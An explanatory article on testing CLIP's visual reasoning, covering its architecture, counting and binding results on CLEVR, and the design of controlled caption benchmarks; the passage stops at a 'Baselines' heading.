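# Visual reasoning in CLIP: tests of counting and relations with CLEVR and simpler synthetic images

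## The question, and how CLIP matches images to captions

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that scores how well a caption fits an image. OpenAI released it in 2021, and *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes how OpenAI trained it on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. Without further training, CLIP could sort photographs by dog breed or make of car by comparing each picture with the names of the categories. This takes recognition, but counting objects, matching colours to shapes, or telling what stands to the left of what may take something more, and it is unclear how much of that CLIP does.

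Joseph (2024) turned this into a research problem in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, a post written with Neel Nanda. Mechanistic interpretability studies how a network's internal parts produce its outputs. Among the harder problems on her list, Joseph proposed testing CLIP for visual reasoning on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-drawn scenes of simple solids. She asked, "Does CLIP have visual reasoning 'circuits'?" A circuit is a set of internal parts that together carry out some computation. She warned that CLIP might do badly on CLEVR, which is a complex dataset, and suggested simpler home-made tasks as a baseline, such as two apples plus two apples making four. She also asked for an open dataset of very simple tasks like these.

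The simple baseline, testing whether CLIP can count, comes before any search for a counting circuit. A circuit explains something a model can do, so if CLIP cannot count four apples, there may be no such circuit to find. Since 2024, the search for circuits has gone furthest in other models. For example, *Counting Circuits* (2026) reports structured circuits for counting in large vision-language models, which answer in words. CLIP instead produces a single number for each image and caption, and how it computes that number determines which tasks we can give it.

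### From pixels to a matching score

CLIP is a dual encoder. One network turns the image into a vector, another turns the caption into a vector, and the two vectors are compared only at the end. Radford and colleagues tried two designs for the image network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. The focus here is on the vision transformer because interpretability tools such as Joseph's analyze that design.

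In the smallest version, ViT-B/32, the encoder takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into a 7 by 7 grid of 49 patches, each 32 by 32 pixels. A linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, and the encoder adds a second vector that marks the patch's position in the grid. To gather information from the patches, it then puts an extra vector at the start of the list, called the class token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the image.

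These 50 vectors pass through twelve layers. In each layer, an attention step lets every position read from every other position, weighting some more than others, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both steps add their results to the vector already there, and interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the encoder normalises the final state of the class token and projects it linearly down to 512 numbers, which form the image embedding. (The larger ViT-L/14 uses 14-pixel patches, 24 layers and an embedding of 768 numbers.) The design has no separate slots for individual objects, so anything the embedding records about them must have reached the class token through attention.

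The text encoder is also a transformer, with twelve layers. It splits the caption into at most 76 word pieces, and each position can read only from itself and earlier positions. The encoder takes the top-layer state at the marker that ends the caption and projects it into the same 512-dimensional space. It receives the words in order, so it has the information to tell "a red cube and a blue sphere" from "a blue cube and a red sphere".

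Write $f(x)$ for the embedding of image $x$ and $g(y)$ for the embedding of caption $y$. The matching score is the cosine similarity of the two:

$$m(x,y)=\frac{f(x)^\top g(y)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(y)\|}$$

The cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. The encoder computes $f(x)$ without using the caption, so it cannot process the image differently depending on the question. For CLIP to match an image to a caption based on the number of spheres, the 512 values in $f(x)$ must already encode that count in a way that affects the similarity with the caption's vector.

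Training shapes both encoders through this score. Radford and colleagues fed in batches of $N=32{,}768$ pairs and computed the score of every image with every caption in the batch. The $N$ true pairs should score high and the $N^2-N$ mismatched ones low. With $m_{ij}$ for the score of image $i$ with caption $j$, the loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{m_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{m_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{m_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{m_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

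The first term measures how well the model picks out an image's caption from all 32,768 in the batch, and the second measures how well it picks out a caption's image. The learned temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in matching score affect the resulting probabilities. Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100, and at that cap a lead of only 0.01 in score gives the better of two captions odds of about 2.7 to 1. Small differences in score can therefore reflect real preferences. But the loss only penalises confusions within a batch, and a batch will seldom contain a caption with the same words in another arrangement, so the pressure to encode arrangement is weak.

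### Zero-shot tests and linear probes

In a zero-shot test, one writes a caption for each possible answer, embeds the image and the captions with the trained model, and picks the caption with the highest matching score. A counting test might use ten captions, from "a photo of one apple" to "a photo of ten apples", so chance accuracy would be one in ten. Radford and colleagues point out that this procedure amounts to a linear classifier whose weights the text encoder generates from the class names. They used it to reach 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories.

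Putting the class name into "A photo of a ..." raised CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points over the bare name, and averaging the embeddings of 80 phrasings added another 3.5. So a zero-shot test measures the image encoder, the text encoder and the phrasing together, and a failure does not show which of them caused it. The CLIP paper lists counting the objects in an image among the tasks the model does poorly on.

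A linear probe tests the image encoder without the text encoder. Researchers run labelled images through the frozen image encoder, train a linear classifier on the resulting vectors, and measure its accuracy on images it has not seen. Radford and colleagues preferred this to retraining the whole network because retraining adapts the representation to each task and can hide failures in the original training. For the vision transformers, they took the features just before the final projection. In ViT-B/32, this gives 768 numbers instead of the 512 that enter the matching score, so their probe could use information that the matching score does not receive.

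Probes for binding, the representation of which attributes belong to the same object, need more care. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, trained a separate probe for each kind of object. For example, one probe predicts the colour of the cube in a scene of two objects. They kept the pairings of colour and shape in the test set out of the training set, so that the probe could not memorise them. The baseline for such a test should be higher than the 0.12 expected from blind guessing among eight colours, because an embedding that merely listed the two colours in the scene would let the probe guess right half the time. Koishigarina and colleagues checked this by training encoders to recognise all the attributes without attaching them to objects, and probes on those encoders still reached 0.66 for images and 0.85 for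 text. An accuracy of 0.7 would therefore be weak evidence of binding, even though it is far above 0.12.

### Five abilities in one picture

"Visual reasoning" covers several abilities, and a model can have some without the others. Suppose a picture shows only a red cube to the left of a blue sphere.

| Ability | A caption that fits | A caption that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Concept recognition | something red | something green |
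| Binding | a red cube and a blue sphere | a blue cube and a red sphere |
| Relations | a red cube to the left of a blue sphere | a blue sphere to the left of a red cube |
| Counting | two objects | three objects |
| Combining steps | one object to the left of the sphere | two objects to the left of the sphere |

For binding and relations, the wrong caption uses the same words as the right one and is called a swap caption. The binding margin is the matching score of the right caption minus that of its swap. A model that records only which concepts occur (a bag of concepts) cannot tell the two captions apart. Another model could get the binding right but the relation wrong, since both relation captions in the table describe a red cube and a blue sphere.

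Counting takes more than recognizing which concepts are present. If a second red cube replaces the blue sphere, the only concepts in the picture are "red" and "cube", as they would be with one cube or five. Combining steps means using the result of one operation in another, such as finding the sphere, then finding what lies to its left, then counting those objects. The apple sum combines steps only if the test requires the model to add, because a model shown all four apples at once can count them instead.

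### Recognition and binding, defined

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, give exact conditions for the top two rows of the table. They start from a fixed set of concepts, such as colour and shape, where concept $i$ can take any value in a set $\mathcal{C}_i$. An object is one choice of value for every concept, for instance (red, cube), and a scene $s$ is a list of objects. Let $V_i(s)$ be the values of concept $i$ that occur in the scene, $x_s$ the image of the scene, and $y_{i,v}$ a caption that names only the value $v$. A model recognises concepts if, for every scene and every concept,

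$$\min_{v\in V_i(s)} m(x_s,y_{i,v})\;>\;\max_{v'\in \mathcal{C}_i\setminus V_i(s)} m(x_s,y_{i,v'})$$

In words, the lowest-scoring colour that is in the picture must still beat the highest-scoring colour that is not, and likewise for shapes. Object recognition has the same form, with whole objects in place of single values. Let $O(s)$ be the set of objects in the scene, $\mathcal{C}$ the set of all possible objects, and $y_o$ a caption that names the object $o$. The condition is

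$$\min_{o\in O(s)} m(x_s,y_o)\;>\;\max_{o'\in \mathcal{C}\setminus O(s)} m(x_s,y_{o'})$$

A model exhibits binding if it meets both conditions.

Suppose there are three colours and three shapes, which make nine possible objects, and a picture contains a red cube and a blue sphere. These two must score higher than the other seven. A green cylinder is easy to reject because nothing in the picture is green or a cylinder. The blue cube and the red sphere are harder because their colours and shapes all appear in the picture. If each object's score were just a part for its colour plus a part for its shape, the scores of the red cube and the blue sphere would add up to the same total as those of the blue cube and the red sphere. The two correct objects then could not both outscore the two incorrect ones, even if the model recognised every colour and shape perfectly.

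Uselis and colleagues call binding cross-modal when the matching score meets the conditions directly, and uni-modal when only a probe trained on one encoder's embeddings can detect it. The conditions are written as all or nothing, but experiments report percentages. When Uselis and colleagues test their own models, some with up to 125,000 possible objects, they compare the true objects only with those made by swapping values between them, which are the comparisons that matter for binding.

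These definitions do not cover position or number. $O(s)$ is a set, so a scene with two identical red cubes has the same $O(s)$ as a scene with one, and swapping left and right does not change it unless we add position as a concept. Counting and relations therefore need their own conditions. For counting, the natural condition is that the caption with the true number scores higher than every caption that names the same kind of object with a different number. Similarly, for relations, the true caption should score higher than the same caption with the objects' roles swapped.

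### What would count as reasoning

Joseph left "visual reasoning" undefined. A workable definition is that a model reasons about a picture when it reaches its answer through intermediate results about that picture, such as which object is the sphere or how many objects are to its left, and when the same procedure works on combinations it has not seen before. Concept recognition does not qualify. Binding is better seen as a precondition, since a model that cannot track which attributes belong together has little to use in further steps. This sets a lower bar than writing out a chain of argument. CLIP would have to do all its reasoning in one pass through its layers, but that pass could in principle include several steps.

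Whether CLIP meets the standard involves three claims that people often confuse: that the matching score is right, that an embedding contains the information, and that some internal mechanism computes that information.

Zero-shot tests with well-chosen wrong captions can provide evidence that CLIP gives the correct caption the highest score, but they test only its behaviour. A model could pick "four apples" over "two apples" because apples cover more of the picture, without representing the number of apples internally.

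Probes test whether an embedding contains the information, which it can even where the matching score fails. On CLEVR, Koishigarina and colleagues found that CLIP scored 0.56 at choosing between the right caption and its swapped version, where guessing gives 0.50. Yet their probes for the colour of a given object reached 0.96 on CLIP's image embeddings and 1.00 on its text embeddings. Radford and colleagues had already found a milder gap across many datasets, with zero-shot accuracy mostly 10 to 25 points below that of a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features.

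A probe, however, is a second model with its own training. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) names the disconnect between the probe and the original network as a main limitation of the method. In work it reviews, removing a property from a network's internal states did not necessarily reduce the network's performance on its original task by much, even when a probe had detected the property accurately. One possible reason, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, is that a state may hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

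To show that a mechanism computes something, one has to intervene on it. Activation patching copies an internal state from a model's run on one image into its run on another and tests whether the output moves towards that of the first image. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied patching and probes to a vision transformer they had fine-tuned to count black blocks, and the two methods disagreed in both directions. In the middle layers, they copied the state of a block from an image with two blocks onto the same block in an image with one. The prediction changed from one to two, although a probe could decode little about the total from such states. In the final layers, probes decoded the count from the block patches with over 90% accuracy, but patching those states did not change the prediction. The class token also held a decodable count by the middle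 layers, but patching it changed the prediction only near the end of the network.

Huang and Chang studied a single network, trained for the task, using blocks that lined up exactly with its patches. They call their account of how the count passes through the network preliminary. CLIP was never trained to output a number, so it may well be organised differently.

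## What CLEVR tests and how CLIP scores on it

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) is a set of 100,000 computer-drawn images with almost a million questions about them. It is well suited to testing visual reasoning, if that means reaching an answer through intermediate results, because its makers wrote out the intermediate steps behind every question. The name stands for Compositional Language and Elementary Visual Reasoning and also refers to Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching him. Johnson and colleagues suspected that many question-answering systems relied on similar cues. A system might answer "What covers the ground?" correctly only because people tend to ask that question when there is snow.

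### How the scenes and questions are made

The software starts with a random scene graph, which lists the objects with their attributes and positions and records whether each is left of, right of, in front of or behind each of the others. Each scene has three to ten objects. An object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, large or small, made of shiny metal or matte rubber, in one of eight colours, which makes 96 possible kinds. Blender, a 3D graphics program, turns the scene graph into an image, with small random shifts in the camera and lights. Objects never intersect, and each is at least partly visible.

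CLEVR defines spatial relations by a simple geometric rule. The software projects the camera's viewing direction onto the ground, and one object is behind another if it lies further along that direction. Left, right and in front work similarly. Distance doesn't matter, so an object at the left edge of the picture is "left of" everything else. Johnson and colleagues chose this rule because the everyday meaning of such words depends on viewpoint and context, and they had trouble generating questions that respected it. The answers of a model that learned "left of" from internet captions might therefore differ from CLEVR's for some pairs of objects, even if they fit normal English usage.

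Each question comes with a functional program, a chain of small operations that a computer can run on the scene graph to get the answer. Suppose a picture shows, from left to right, a large blue metal cube, a small green rubber cylinder, a small red rubber sphere, a large gray metal sphere and a small blue rubber cube. The question "How many things are left of the red thing?" has this program:

`count(relate(left, unique(filter_color(red, scene()))))`

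It runs from the inside out:

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| `scene` | all five objects |
| `filter_color`, red | a set containing only the red sphere |
| `unique` | the red sphere, as a single object |
| `relate`, left | the blue cube and the green cylinder on its left |
| `count` | 2 |

If the picture had two red things, `unique` would raise an error and the software would reject the question as ill-posed. Adding a filter for blue just before the count changes the question to "How many blue things are left of the red thing?" and the answer to 1. The picture also has a blue cube on the right, so a model has to identify which blue object is on which side. Finding the red sphere tests recognition, `relate` tests relations, `count` tests counting, and the whole chain tests whether the model can combine them. A phrase with two attributes, such as "the red sphere", also tests binding when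 the scene contains other red things and other spheres.

Johnson and colleagues wrote 90 templates for such programs, each with several English phrasings. They discarded questions with superfluous parts and sampled so that no answer to a template would be much more common than the others. This worked less well for counting, where always giving the most frequent answer was right on 35% of questions and a network given only the question reached 42%. Some relation questions also have a shortcut. To find "the purple cube in front of the yellow metal sphere", it may be enough to look for a purple cube in the front half of the picture. Johnson and colleagues' best model did significantly worse on questions about an object's attributes when this shortcut could not answer them, and they concluded that the models had not learned what the spatial words mean.

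### Models that learned CLEVR

The best model that Johnson and colleagues tested in 2016 got 52% of the counting questions right. Within two years, models trained on CLEVR's questions had nearly solved the dataset. Hudson and Manning (2018), in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*, reported that a network called MAC scored 98.9% overall and 97.1% on counting, compared with 92.6% and 86.7% for people. In each of twelve steps, MAC picks out some words of the question, looks for the matching regions of the image, and adds what it finds to a running memory. Most of the remaining errors were counts that were off by one or came from objects largely hidden by others.

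A year later, *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) got the same overall score with a more explicit design. The system detects the objects, translates the question into a program and runs the program on those objects. It represents a set, such as "the red things", as a list of probabilities with one entry per object, so counting is little more than adding up the list. With a tenth of the training images, it still reached 98.9%, while MAC fell to 67.3%.

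MAC's success shows that CLEVR is learnable. MAC used a fixed image network trained on ImageNet photographs, and only the layers on top were trained on CLEVR. So features from ordinary photographs can carry enough information to count computer-drawn solids.

But MAC received those features as a 14 by 14 grid, with one vector per region, and weighted the regions according to the question. Several of the 2016 models instead received one vector for the whole image, which is also what CLIP's matching score uses. On counting questions, the more elaborate of these models did about as well as the network that never saw the image. Johnson and colleagues took this as a sign that the single vector held little information about number. Their best model had access to the grid. The models differed in other ways too, but the comparison makes the single vector a plausible bottleneck.

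High scores on CLEVR can also hide weaknesses on simpler tasks. Mao and colleagues wrote plain questions such as "How many red objects are there?" IEP, an earlier model, answered 96.9% of CLEVR's questions correctly but 90.6% of these. The team also trained models on short questions about scenes with fewer than six objects, then tested them on scenes of all sizes. MAC dropped from 97.3% to 92.9%, while the team's own system stayed near 99%. For this test, they removed questions that required counting more than six objects, because the other models couldn't count sets of arbitrary size.

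Models also had trouble with new combinations of shape and colour. Johnson and colleagues trained their models on scenes where cubes came only in gray, blue, brown or yellow and cylinders only in the other four colours, then tested them with the two palettes swapped. Their best model's accuracy at naming the colour of a cube or cylinder fell from 85% to 51%. Mao and colleagues' system scored almost 99% on both versions, but they had pretrained and frozen the parts that separate colour from shape.

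In an experiment close to CLIP's own task, Mao and colleagues wrote captions such as "There is a big yellow cylinder in front of a gray object" and asked whether each one was true of an image. Their system was right 97.0% of the time, compared with 68.9% for a standard network for matching images with text. CLEVR's relations can therefore be judged from captions, at least by a system that represents each object separately.

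### CLIP on the reduced task

CLEVR's questions don't suit a model that only ranks captions, and Radford and colleagues used a much smaller task, which they call CLEVR Counts. They took 2,500 random CLEVR images, 2,000 for training a linear probe and 500 for testing, and sorted them into eight classes, one for each possible number of objects from three to ten. Uniform guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

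In CLEVR's notation, the task is `count(scene())`. It has no filter or relation, so it tests only counting, one of the five abilities in the earlier table. It also leaves out the totals one and two, which are probably the ones captions state most often and the easiest to start with.

The table gives percentage accuracies for five of the CLIP models, with ImageNet as a measure of how well each recognises objects. Models whose names start with RN are convolutional networks, and a suffix such as x16 gives the approximate compute relative to the smallest of them.

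| Model | ImageNet, zero-shot | CLEVR Counts, zero-shot | CLEVR Counts, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RN101 | 62.2 | 28.1 | 50.3 |
| RN50x4 | 65.8 | 17.0 | 52.5 |
| RN50x16 | 70.5 | 17.6 | 53.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.6 | 23.4 | 57.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 57.8 |

Every model beats guessing, but not by much in the zero-shot test. Radford and colleagues cite the result as one sign of the "poor capability of zero-shot CLIP on more complex tasks". They acknowledge that a zero-shot test may be unfair for a task such as spotting tumours in lymph nodes, which most people couldn't do without training either, but they list counting among the tasks that non-experts can do reliably.

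Making the models larger helped very little. Among the convolutional networks, the smallest of the three in the table has the highest zero-shot score. From ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14, ImageNet accuracy rose by almost seven points, while the zero-shot counting score rose by 0.9 points, or four or five images out of 500. With a test set that small, each score could be off by about four points either way from sampling alone. The probe scores rise slightly with size within each family, but the differences are too small to mean much. Averaged over 39 evaluations, the error of CLIP's convolutional models fell smoothly as compute grew, but Radford and colleagues note that results on individual tasks were far noisier. They couldn't say whether larger models were worse at some tasks or whether the results varied from one training run to another. All these models date from 2021, so their scores don't show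 how well newer contrastive models count.

Learning from captions gave CLIP no visible advantage here. In the same comparison, a large EfficientNet trained without captions did slightly better than the best CLIP model under a linear probe, though Radford and colleagues describe both scores as still low. A version of SimCLRv2, which learns from images alone, reached 57.2%, and an ordinary ResNet trained on ImageNet's labels reached 43.2%.

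These percentages also don't measure how far off the wrong answers were. A model that could only tell three to six objects from seven to ten, and guessed within that range, would score 25%, about what ViT-L/14 gets zero-shot. A model that could always narrow the total to two neighbouring numbers would score 50%. CLIP's scores are consistent with a rough sense of few and many, but also with other patterns of error. The average size of the error would help to distinguish these.

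### Why a low score is ambiguous

Several things could go wrong between the image and the final ranking. A different change to the test should raise the score in each case, so each possibility needs its own control.

| Possible cause of a low score | Control that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| CLIP has seldom seen images like these | Test colours and shapes in the same images, and test counting in photographs |
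| Objects are too small or partly hidden | Keep the totals but make the objects large and well separated |
| The captions are worded unlike those in training | Try several phrasings for each total, such as "five objects" and "5 things" |
| The text encoder does not distinguish the number words | Compare the caption embeddings for different numbers, without any image |
| The model does not keep attributes with their objects | Use swap captions for scenes with a fixed number of objects |
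| The model cannot use one result in the next step | Test each step separately, then the chain, on the same images |

CLIP may do poorly on CLEVR partly because the images are unfamiliar. Radford and colleagues found no overlap between CLEVR and CLIP's training data, and they showed how badly CLIP can do on images unlike those it has seen. Zero-shot CLIP read 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly, and a simple classifier working on the raw pixels did better. But unfamiliarity can't explain everything. Koishigarina and colleagues' probes recovered the colours of particular objects from CLIP's embeddings of CLEVR images, and MAC counted well using features trained on photographs. CLIP's encoder evidently captures a good deal about these scenes, even if it doesn't capture the number of objects.

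People score 86.7% on CLEVR's counting questions, which suggests that small and hidden objects make some scenes hard for anyone. CLIP's 58% is much lower, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the counting questions often ask about only part of a scene. Patch size may matter more for CLIP than small or hidden objects do, because a coarse patch can contain parts of two objects. The finer 16 by 16 grid of ViT-L/14 brought almost no gain over the 14 by 14 grid of ViT-B/16, but the grids are so similar that this is only weak evidence against patch size mattering.

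Radford and colleagues treat the accuracy of a fully trained linear probe as a rough ceiling on what zero-shot captions could achieve, since zero-shot classification also uses a linear classifier. On CLEVR Counts, the probe scores below 60%, more than 30 points above the zero-shot score. Better captions are unlikely to close that gap, since they gained almost five points on average across 36 datasets. Even if they did close it, CLIP would still be wrong about four times in ten.

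The ceiling is uncertain because the probe had only 2,000 training images, about 250 for each total, and more might improve its score. The probe's higher score may come partly from training on CLEVR images and adapting to their look, or from using the features before CLIP's final projection. Training a probe on the final embeddings and varying the number of training images could separate these effects. A later section covers how probes perform on CLIP's embeddings of such scenes in general.

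A model that does well on CLEVR's original questions can still do poorly when the questions are worded differently. Hudson and Manning's network answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but only 57.4% of the questions people wrote about CLEVR images. Fine-tuning on 18,000 human-written questions raised the latter score to 81.5%. Some of the human-written questions also required new skills, such as judging distance, so vocabulary doesn't explain the whole drop.

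CLIP can at least tell written numerals apart. Its zero-shot accuracy on MNIST rose from 56.0% for ViT-B/16 to 87.2% for ViT-L/14, while its counting score hardly changed. Matching a picture of the digit 7 to the caption "7" requires only recognizing the symbol's shape, not connecting it to a quantity such as seven apples. Counting requires the text encoder to place "seven objects" where it matches images of seven things, which MNIST doesn't test.

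Binding and multi-step computation matter mostly for CLEVR's full questions. In CLEVR Counts, the total doesn't depend on which object is red, and finding it takes only one operation unless the model counts the objects one by one. The model does have to distinguish neighbouring objects, so that it counts two gray spheres side by side as two. CLIP could fail at this even if it matched every colour to the right shape. So neither a poor nor a perfect score on CLEVR Counts would show whether CLIP can bind attributes or follow a chain of steps.

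The probe's accuracy of 50 to 58% also needs a control, because a probe could get some of the way there by measuring how much of the picture the objects cover. One could shrink the objects as their number grows, keeping the total area they cover constant. If accuracy then fell to 12.5%, the earlier result came from measuring area.

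## How to design simpler tests of counting and relations

CLIP's low score on CLEVR has too many possible causes to be informative, so a better test would add one difficulty at a time. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022) does this with computer-drawn cubes, spheres and cylinders. Its easiest images show a single object, and the model must pick the correct phrase, such as "red cube", from five. Other images show two objects, and some of the wrong phrases combine the colour of one with the shape of the other. In the relational images, the phrases state where one object is relative to the other.

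### A ladder of tasks

The table extends this idea to counting.

| Task | Picture | Right caption | Wrong caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name one object | a red cube | a cube | a sphere |
| Name two objects | a red cube to the left of a blue sphere | a cube and a sphere | a cube and a cylinder |
| Bind colour to shape | the same | a red cube and a blue sphere | a blue cube and a red sphere |
| Order left and right | the same | a cube to the left of a sphere | a sphere to the left of a cube |
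| Count identical shapes | four red cubes | four cubes | five cubes |
| Count only the red ones | two red and three blue cubes | two red cubes | three red cubes |
| Add two groups | two cubes on the left, three on the right | five cubes | four cubes |

A model that represents an image as a bag of concepts would pass the two naming tasks and guess on everything below them. If a model passes one task and fails another that adds a single demand, that demand is the likely cause, provided nothing else has changed. The tasks of naming two objects, binding and ordering therefore use the same picture with different captions. Not every task depends on the ones above it, though. Counting identical cubes doesn't require telling left from right, so a model could fail at ordering and still count.

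In *ReCLIP* (2022), Subramanian, Merrill and colleagues ran a small version of this comparison. They generated CLEVR-style scenes and had CLIP choose between "A blue sphere to the left of a red cylinder" and the same caption with "right" in place of "left". In the control task, the captions only listed the objects, and the wrong caption named one that wasn't in the scene. CLIP got at least 89% of the control items right but only about half of the spatial ones, so unfamiliar images can't have been the main problem.

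A model can solve the addition task, like the apple sum, by counting everything at once. Comparing its results with those for five scattered cubes therefore tests only whether splitting the cubes into groups disrupts counting. To make the task harder, one could draw circles around the two groups, leave some cubes outside, and ask how many cubes are inside the circles, so that counting everything would give the wrong answer.

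### Captions that give the answer away

A model should need the picture to tell that a caption is wrong, but many published tests break this rule. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined three collections, VL-CheckList, ARO and CREPE, which ask a model to find the right caption for a photograph among similar wrong ones. Programs had produced the wrong captions by replacing, swapping or shuffling words, with results such as "The grass is eating the horse". Hsieh and colleagues gave only the captions to two text-only models, one that rates plausibility and one that checks grammar. On nine of ten tasks, choosing whichever caption one of these models rated higher was more accurate than all 17 CLIP models tested. On ARO's attribute task, the plausibility model was right 82.6% of the time and the best CLIP model 63.4%.

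With this shortcut, a model could raise its score just by learning which captions sound odd. The shortcut doesn't explain CLIP's low scores, because CLIP had the same captions.

Hsieh and colleagues built a replacement, SugarCrepe, with 7,512 items. They had ChatGPT write wrong captions that were sensible and grammatical, and they removed by hand any that were true of the photograph. To balance the remaining items, they computed how much higher each of the two text-only models rated the right caption than the wrong one. They sorted the items into a grid by these two differences and kept equal numbers from each cell and its mirror image, where both differences have the opposite sign. On the final set, the text-only models scored about 50%, while people scored between 97% and 100% on every type of item.

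Balancing against two models removes only the cues those models detect. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, trained a captioning model and tested it on SugarCrepe's captions without the images. After further training on captions from COCO, the photo collection behind SugarCrepe, it scored 82.4%, compared with 72.9% for CLIP's ViT-B/32. Length was one of the remaining cues. Some wrong captions add an object or an attribute, and each extra word lowers the total probability a language model assigns to a sentence. A language model that chose the more probable caption got over 90% of these items right.

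Counting tests can have the same flaw. VALSE, another benchmark that Udandarao and colleagues checked, has three sets of counting items. On one, a language model that saw only the captions scored 68.0%, while CLIP scored 57.5%. On the other two, the text-only models did little better than guessing, and CLIP scored about 62%.

Udandarao and colleagues recommend drawing right and wrong captions from the same source. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) removes the problem another way, through the design of the test. Each of its 400 items has two photographs and two captions made of the same words, like "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree". Each caption is right for one photograph and wrong for the other. A model that ignores the photographs chooses the same caption for both, so it is right exactly once, however odd one of the captions sounds.

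### Scoring in both directions

An item with two pictures and two captions gives four matching scores, from which Thrush and colleagues compute three results. An item passes the text score if the model picks the right caption for both pictures, the image score if the model picks the right picture for both captions, and the group score if the model does both. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) gives the chance levels as 1/4, 1/4 and 1/6. The last is 1/6 because both right pairings must outscore both wrong ones, and with four random scores, each of the six possible pairs is equally likely to be the top two.

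The two directions can disagree sharply. In *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025), CLIP's text score on Winoground is 31.3%, a little above chance, but its image score is 11.0%, far below it. To see how this can happen, write $m_{ij}$ for the matching score of picture $i$ with caption $j$, where both are 0 or 1 and the right pairs have $i=j$. Any four scores fit the form

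$$m_{ij}=u+(-1)^i a+(-1)^j b+(-1)^{i+j}d$$

Here $u$ is the average score, $a$ measures how much higher one picture scores than the other across both captions, and $b$ measures how much higher one caption scores than the other across both pictures. Only $d$ depends on which caption goes with which picture. The text score requires $d>|b|$, the image score requires $d>|a|$, and the group score requires both. An image score below chance therefore suggests that $|a|$ is usually larger than $|d|$, which means that one picture scores higher with both captions.

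This also gives a cleaner measure of whether a model's scores reflect the arrangement at all. The binding margin, averaged over the two pictures, equals $2d$, so any general tendency to score one picture or caption higher cancels out. The share of items with $d>0$ has a chance level of 50%. If that share is high but the group score is low, the arrangement does affect the model's scores, but other differences between the pictures or captions affect them more.

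Relation tests also need to show every pair of objects in both orders. The held-out relational images in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* all show a cylinder in front of a cube. CLIP scored 0% on them, while guessing among five captions would give 20%. Half of its errors swapped the two objects and half reversed the relation word, as would happen if CLIP always preferred the same wrong phrase, such as "cylinder behind cube". If the set had included equally many images of a cube in front of a cylinder, the same preference would have given correct answers on those, and the average would have been about 50%.

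### Controls for counting

Covered area is one of several things that change with the number of objects. If a picture shows $n$ discs of radius $r$ scattered over a region of area $F$, their total area is $A=n\pi r^2$ and their density is $\rho=n/F$. If $r$ stays fixed, $A$ grows with $n$. If $A$ stays fixed, $r$ has to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so going from three discs to four makes each about 13% narrower. No set of pictures can hold both $r$ and $A$ constant as $n$ changes, so the test needs one set with fixed $r$ and another with fixed $A$.

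Density also rises with the number of discs if the region stays the same size, but it stays constant if the region's area grows in proportion to the number. Combining the two size rules with the two region rules gives four kinds of picture. Spacing can vary separately, because the same discs in the same region can be spread evenly or bunched into clumps. Even with a fixed total area, the total length of the outlines grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so to rule out that a model is responding to edges, the test needs another set of pictures in which $r$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

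The mix of numbers in a test also matters, because a model can score points by repeating a common answer. In *CountVideoBench*, Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine video benchmarks with counting questions and found that the three most common answers covered between 45% and 93% of the videos. In one benchmark, a model that always answered "three" would score 33%. CountVideoBench itself has 100 computer-drawn videos for each of 26 totals, in runs of neighbouring numbers such as 18 to 22. Because the totals were equally common, the researchers could see that each of 16 video-language models favoured certain numbers, did well on those and failed on the numbers next to them. These models answer in words, so CLIP may behave differently, but a test of CLIP should also report accuracy for each number and how often the model gives each answer.

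Chapus and colleagues summarised the tally with an effective number of answers, $2^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the answers in bits. It is 1 for a model that always gives the same answer and 26 for one that uses 26 answers equally often. They also gave each object a faint surface texture and kept objects a minimum distance apart, since even people find it hard to count identical objects packed closely together.

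### New combinations and several wordings

Any test that involves training, including a linear probe, should hold out some combinations of attributes. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* splits 24 combinations of colour and shape into 14 for training, 2 for validation and 8 for the final test. Every colour and shape appears in training, so only the combinations in the final test are new. Without this split, fine-tuning CLIP on the two-object task would have seemed to work. The fine-tuned model scored 87% on the training combinations but 0.25% on the held-out ones, presumably because it had learned to choose phrases it had seen before.

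A zero-shot test has no training set of its own from which to hold out combinations, but CLIP's internet data heavily favours some combinations over others. "Red apple" is a common phrase and "blue apple" is not, so a model might choose "red apple" whatever the image shows. A test can control for this by including unusual combinations and making each one the right answer as often as the wrong one.

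CLIP's scores also depend on phrasing, so a test should use several wordings and report the spread. Choosing the best wording after seeing the results inflates accuracy. If five wordings each gave independent random answers on 500 two-way items, the best would average about 52.6% accuracy. Choosing the wording on separate items, or averaging the matching scores over all wordings, avoids this problem.

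### Baselines

A percentage means little without the scores that simpler strategies would get on the same items.

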